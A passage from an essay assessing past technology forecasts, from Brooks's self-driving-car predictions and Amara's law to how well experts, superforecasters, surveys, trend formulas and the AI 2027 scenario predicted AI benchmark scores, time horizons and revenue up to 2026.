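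Luu's conclusion about detailed knowledge is plausible and fits the chess forecast. But people who know a subject well may also choose safer predictions. To separate skill from caution, a reviewer would need several forecasters to answer the same questions in advance.

### Brooks and self-driving cars

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum, has come closer than most to keeping a fair record of his predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel. Brooks (2021) explains that he promised to review them every January for 32 years because people usually make predictions without being held to account. He considered himself a realist, though others had called him a pessimist.

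*Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) colours each of Brooks's predictions once its date has passed or events have settled it. Green means that he was right, red that he was too pessimistic and blue that he was too optimistic. The colours are more informative than a percentage because they show the direction of his errors.

Many of the predictions take the form "no earlier than" a given year, which makes them easy for a sceptic to get right, because they fail only if the event happens before that year. They are still useful because they contradicted what companies were saying. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none. Kurzweil had expected self-driving cars on special roads by 2009.

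Brooks expected a driverless taxi service with fixed stops in a major American city no earlier than 2021, and one that could pick up and drop off passengers anywhere within a limited area no earlier than 2032. In June 2024 Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a service without fixed stops to everyone in San Francisco. Passengers ride with nobody at the wheel, so on a plain reading of "driverless" he was at least eight years too pessimistic. The term is open to interpretation, though, because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck, as Brooks has stressed.

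Hardware trends would not have helped much in predicting either date. Cars gained far more computing power over this period, but the companies also had to handle rare events on the road, show regulators that the cars were safe, and map and staff each new city. Those tasks took longer than Musk expected but less time than Brooks expected.

### Is Amara's law true?

Roy Amara, who led a forecasting organisation called the Institute for the Future, is known for saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Kurzweil makes the same claim about people who think linearly. If this is true, forecasts should be too optimistic about the near future and too cautious about the distant future.

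Exponential growth bias can explain only one half of Amara's pattern, the underestimate of the long run. A straight line that continues the latest slope of an exponential curve lies below the curve at every later date, so someone who extrapolates that way will underestimate the short run as well. For people to overestimate the short run, they must also start with inflated hopes, perhaps because a company has just announced a product and nobody has yet discovered the practical problems.

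Kurzweil's predictions were too optimistic about 2009 and more so about 2019. This fits the part of Amara's law that says people overestimate a technology's short-run effects, but not the part that says they underestimate its long-run effects. His record doesn't refute the law, since he was deliberately correcting for linear thinking and may have overcorrected. But it does mean that forecasters can't safely use the law as a reason to make long-range predictions bolder. Farmer and Lafond's longest-range price forecasts were also slightly too optimistic.

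Amara's law says that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Self-driving cars fit both halves only if the two mistakes can come from different people. Musk overestimated short-run progress, while Brooks, who had rightly doubted such promises, underestimated the progress that followed. Cotra also seems to have underestimated algorithmic progress over just a few years, which is the opposite of the short-run error the law predicts.

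The usual way of scoring forecasts also hides underestimates. Graders mark a prediction false if it says a technology will be common by 2019 and it isn't, but they usually mark a prediction of modest improvement true even when the actual improvement is far larger. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told volunteers to ignore how specific or trivial a statement was, so even a very timid prediction could earn full marks. Lists of predictions also leave out whatever the forecaster failed to imagine. The low scores in Armstrong's surveys are therefore good evidence that Kurzweil expected too much of the technologies he named, but they can't show whether he expected too little change overall.

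People who quote Amara's law usually have in mind the internet or another technology that disappointed its early investors and later changed daily life. They seldom mention technologies like artificial moons, which fell short of expectations early on and still do. A forecaster doesn't yet know which kind a new technology will be.

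## How have forecasts of AI progress made since 2020 turned out?

Recent AI forecasts are easier to grade than Kurzweil's. Most specify a test, a score and a date, so graders don't have to decide what a word like "common" means.

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, set up an early contest of this kind in August 2021. Through the forecasting site Hypermind, he paid people to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition maths problems. Steinhardt graded the first round in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

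A larger tournament followed in 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. It included 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events). The Institute now also surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Panel members forecast programming scores in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and time horizons in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

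In early 2025, two groups forecast some of the same AI benchmark scores. AI Digest surveyed 421 people, most of whom had a few years' experience in AI, while Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used formulas. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the survey's median answers with the results. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might take over AI research. The Project later graded the scenario's early predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

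Several of these forecasts use the same tests. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs to fix, and Cybench consists of tasks from cybersecurity competitions. RE-Bench contains machine-learning research problems, and a score of 1 matches a human expert. FrontierMath contains very hard maths problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro contains competition programming problems.

| Made | Forecaster | Method | Prediction | Outcome |
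|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug–Sept 2021 | Hypermind, for Steinhardt | Paid judgement | 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 50.3% |
| 2022 | Forecasting Research Institute tournament | Judgement and debate | Chance of gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025: 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Gold-level score in July 2025 |
| Early 2025 | AI Digest survey | Judgement, often using trends | End of 2025: SWE-bench Verified 88%, Cybench 62%, RE-Bench 1.1, FrontierMath 40% | 80.9%, 82%, 1.13, 40.7% |
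| Feb 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues | Formula based on release dates | January 2026: SWE-bench Verified 87%, Cybench 66%, RE-Bench 0.73 | 80.9%, 82%, 1.13 |
| April 2025 | AI Futures Project, AI 2027 | Scenario based partly on trends | SWE-bench Verified 85% by mid-2025; leading company's annualised revenue $18 billion in 2025 | 74.5%; about $20 billion |
| Sept 2025 | Schrittwieser | Extended time horizons | AI works alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026 | Yes at 50% success; the 80% horizon was about three hours in May |
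| Nov–Dec 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute panel, experts | Judgement | 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems in 2026 | At least 33% |
| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute panel, experts | Judgement | 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

Schrittwieser also predicted that at least one model would match human experts across many industries by the end of 2026. Whether this proves correct will depend heavily on the test, since models do far better on short, clearly specified tasks than on whole freelance projects.

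### Panels expected too little on benchmarks

When Steinhardt's contest opened, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. On 30 June 2022, the day the first questions closed, Google published results for its Minerva model, which scored 50.3%. The forecasters had not expected scores above 50% until 2025, so they were wrong by about three years. Their forecast for June 2022 would have looked much better if Google had published a day later, but the three-year error would have remained.

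They also underestimated progress on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, predicting a top score of 57.1%, but the best model reached 68%. Their forecasts were slightly too low on a video-recognition test and too high on a test that uses images altered to fool the system. Their largest errors were in language and maths.

Forecasts in the 2022 tournament followed a similar pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, across the olympiad question and three benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

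One cause of these errors resembles exponential growth bias. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) grades his own forecasts and admits that he hadn't fully appreciated how scores rise from a low base. On an S-curve, going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, because each roughly doubles the odds of a right answer. The forecasters in Steinhardt's contest expected the odds of a right answer on MATH to double in their first year, but the odds rose about 14-fold.

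The panel's time-horizon forecast shows a different cause. When the survey opened in April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year implies a doubling time of about seven months, close to METR's trend since 2019. At the much faster recent rate of doubling every four months, the horizon would reach 6.4 hours by then. Todd, who is on the panel, predicted six hours. The median expert was therefore projecting exponential growth at the older, slower rate rather than linear growth.

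The experts' forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was clearly too low, but the size of the error is uncertain. They expected a score of 33% only by the end of 2030, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey. Todd gives a higher best score, 53%, for the end of 2025. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post points out that the test set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's 33% was five correct answers, and three more or fewer would have moved its score by 20 percentage points. Before GPT-5.2, four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones.

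The AI Digest survey is an exception to the pattern. Its medians for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exactly right, and its median for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Respondents could also give ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the five benchmarks, 70% to 87% of these ranges contained it, so respondents knew roughly how uncertain they were.

Many of these respondents follow AI closely, and half of the group expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. That belief doesn't explain their accuracy. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected this to happen later predicted benchmark results slightly more accurately, although the difference was not statistically significant.

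### Scenarios that were too fast

The AI Futures Project compared actual progress with the AI 2027 scenario and found that, by early 2026, the scenario's quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure is an average across categories such as benchmarks, revenue and compute. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives a higher figure, 75%, because seven of them concern compute, which grew mostly on schedule.

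The Project predicted the growth of computing power fairly well, but it attributes most of its uncertainty to not knowing what abilities a given amount of computing will produce.

The grade for time horizons depends on which curve is used for comparison. METR's 80% horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path in the Project's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the path on the Project's published graph, which contained an error. The typical path rises to about three working weeks by the end of 2026. To reach that length from the 3.1 hours METR reported in May, the horizon would have to double more than five times in under eight months.

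According to Todd, progress up to October 2026 had moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. But in November, the Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in AI 2027. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of the Project's model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. The Project now expects an AI system that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

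That is a large change to base mainly on one report, especially since METR's estimate of AI's share of the acceleration was a guess. But in the company data that Naam uses, the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than either AI 2027 or an extension of METR's chart would imply. Both findings could be correct, because AI could speed up research by doing many short tasks very cheaply even if it still fails at long ones.

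Another trend-based forecast has a mixed record. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay, added up expected gains from computing power and better methods to predict human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong one was that open-source models would fall behind, which no trend in computing power could have settled.

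Individuals have sometimes predicted progress much too early. Elon Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false. It also marks as false a bet that AI would be able to prove theorems as well as a particular programmer by the end of that year. Todd suggests that if an AI company's leader says something will happen in six months, it will probably take between six and eighteen months.

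### Revenue and "weakly general AI"

Forecasters underestimated revenue even when they were right about benchmarks. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the 80% ranges contained the right answer.

The revenue forecasts were too low partly because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure, from August 2024. But many respondents also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to grow two- or threefold in a year, and it grew 4.8-fold. Epoch AI calculates that revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, so even threefold growth would have brought it to only $19.2 billion.

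AI 2027 was also too cautious about revenue. Todd reports that it forecast annualised revenue of $38 billion for the largest company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own end-of-year forecast of $225 billion may be too high. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

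Forecasts of when general AI will arrive have sometimes moved later. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved back between August 2025 and July 2026, even though AI systems repeatedly broke benchmark records during those months. In July 2026, the median was 23 August 2028.

These facts are compatible. If forecasters think an event has the same chance of happening every year, their median date moves a year later with each year that passes without the event. The Metaculus question also requires a single system to pass a demanding Turing test, a language test and a school maths exam, and to learn an old Atari game. A company could build a system that far exceeds most of these requirements without entering it for the Turing test. Such a date is therefore a poor summary of how fast forecasters think AI is improving.

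Open Philanthropy analysed a Metaculus tournament on AI and found that its forecasts, taken together, did not clearly overestimate or underestimate the pace of progress. The forecasts only narrowly beat chance.

### Did it help to extend a curve?

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The group's median forecast was much better than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either. The 38 questions also covered energy, nuclear weapons and disease, and many concerned things that change slowly, so the result doesn't show that the trend rule would have predicted AI benchmarks.

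In early 2025, people and a formula predicted the same three benchmark scores. Their forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were almost the same, and both were too high. Both were far too low on Cybench, though the formula was slightly closer. People did much better on RE-Bench, where the formula predicted 0.73 and the best measured score was 1.13. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that the formula's forecasts might be too low because they left out the new reasoning models. Many of the human forecasters had just seen those models break records.

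Pimpale and colleagues used a model's release date, rather than computing power, as the main input to their formula. They predicted a general ability score from the date, then a benchmark score from the ability score. They compared this method with others by hindcasting the scores of 38 models on six older benchmarks.

| Steps in the forecast | Typical error starting from training compute | Typical error starting from release date |
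|---|---|---|
| Straight to the benchmark score | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through users' ratings of the models | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through a general score from other benchmarks | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

Forecasts based on the date were better than those based on compute in both two-step versions, but slightly worse in the direct one. These differences are uncertain because few models set records and some test periods lasted only two months. Developers had stopped publishing training compute for most leading models, so forecasters often had to use the date.

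A release date works as a predictor because compute, methods and data all improved over time. Using it to forecast assumes that their combined rate of improvement will stay the same. If budgets stopped growing, the forecast would keep rising anyway, because the formula doesn't account for such a change.

Judgement can work well when forecasters break a problem into parts. In July 2022, Steinhardt made his own forecasts for the following year by combining past trends with a list of likely improvements, such as larger models and better training data. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result of 69.6% was only slightly below his median and the MMLU result slightly above it. He ranked himself about level with Metaculus, ahead of the tournament's AI experts and further ahead of the superforecasters. Two results are a small sample, and he graded himself, but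 he had published his reasoning in advance.

He also points out that superforecasters' early answers put the top of their plausible range for MATH in 2024 at 55%, although Minerva had recently scored 50%. They had apparently missed that result, and they raised their forecasts later in the tournament. For forecasts a year or two ahead, knowing the latest result may matter more than whether the forecaster extrapolates a trend or reasons from arguments.

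Forecasters who extend a curve must also decide how much of the past to use. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older rate, so he often forecast something halfway between the two. Progress stayed on the faster trend, and his forecasts were too low. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a similar mistake, made after the faster trend was well known. A January forecast of the 50% time horizon for the whole of 2026 already looked clearly too low by early March.

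### How the choice of tests affects the record

These results probably overstate how much forecasters underestimate AI in general. People tend to write forecasting questions about new, hard benchmarks, where scores have plenty of room to rise, and companies work to raise those scores. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, and that some people's job is to improve results on it. Also, when a question asks about the best score so far, the answer can't fall over time.

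Benchmarks also favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, as Naam notes. Developers can use the same marking in reinforcement learning, so models are likely to improve fastest on these tasks. They may improve much more slowly at tidying up an ambiguous project or persuading a reluctant client, but few forecasters have a score to predict for such work.

The 2022 tournament also covered other technologies, and the forecasters were too optimistic about them. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually removed. The same people can therefore be too cautious about one technology and too optimistic about another, which forecasts of AI benchmarks alone would not show.

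A second distortion appears when scores approach a benchmark's maximum. Todd predicted in 2025 that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 94% by September 2026. His 2030 forecast may still prove almost exactly right, even though models came close to that score more than three years early. Near the maximum, the benchmark can't distinguish a model that barely solves its problems from one that could solve much harder ones.

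New benchmarks are hard to design. A newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math* argues that designers must now give up at least one convenient feature, such as short tasks, easy grading or problems that human experts solve better than AI. These features make a benchmark cheap to run and its results easy to interpret, so future forecasts may be harder to grade.

Faulty questions can also make progress look slow. Epoch AI doubted that flaws explained why SWE-bench Verified scores ended 2025 below the forecasts, because earlier analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10%. OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of those, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 16% of the benchmark, so a model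 that solved every other problem would score only about 84% unless it happened to write the solutions the tests accepted. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems during training, which would raise scores.

With a ceiling that low, the forecasts of 87% and 88% may have been reasonable predictions of programming ability. FrontierMath also contained errors, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June update that addressed them in 42% of all its problems. Some of the rise in scores between the end of 2025 and September 2026 may therefore come from corrected questions.

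### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

Forecasters can extrapolate a score only once it has started to change. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Epoch AI, 2025), Erdil argues that extrapolation often works for tasks that AI already does at a basic level but fails for tasks that it does very badly or can't do at all. He expects most of AI's future economic value to come from this second group.

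He gives examples of people who assumed that future AI would be a better version of the AI they knew. In 2013, the researchers Frey and Osborne wrote that computers could do only what programmers could set out as rules. A 2016 table of important AI abilities by Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, did not include programming, mathematics or answering questions about a text. Within ten years, these were among the abilities people cared about most.

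Erdil makes the same criticism of the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started from studies suggesting that language models could help with 20% of tasks and that automation would be worth the cost in 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. He assumed costs on those tasks would fall by about 15%. Erdil considers this a reasonable estimate for a better version of existing chatbots. But the estimate holds the list of tasks fixed for ten years, and that list is the part most likely to change.

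FrontierMath is a small test of his argument. When the AI Digest survey opened, the best score was 2%, and forecasts made then were about 30% too low. OpenAI soon announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, and forecasts made after that were about 10% too high. Forecasters were more accurate once they had a substantial score to work from, but they also had more recent information.

Research mathematics is a stronger example. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, though mathematicians may take years to confirm it. In late November, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and a human collaborator had proved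 another, the Riemann hypothesis, in a form that a computer can check.

If either proof is correct, the median researcher's forecast was almost thirty years too late. Todd, who had followed the field closely, gave the event a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. An OpenAI researcher's forecast was months too early, giving a 60% chance that one of the company's models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025.

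For tasks without a trend, Erdil would start from the human brain, as Kurzweil and Cotra did. He argues that developers already have enough computing and data to match what a person uses in a lifetime, but lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution needed at most about 10⁴⁵ operations to find one. Developers have used perhaps 10³⁰ so far, and Erdil assumes that each of the fifteen tenfold increases between the two figures is equally likely to be the one that succeeds. He expects total computing to grow about a thousandfold by 2030, which is three of those increases and gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model. He thinks the true chance is higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

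This method at least allows for abilities that no benchmark yet measures. But the 10% comes almost entirely from the assumption that every tenfold step is equally likely to succeed, and there is little evidence for that. The forecast is also much harder to grade than a predicted score on MATH, since a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030 is compatible with either outcome.
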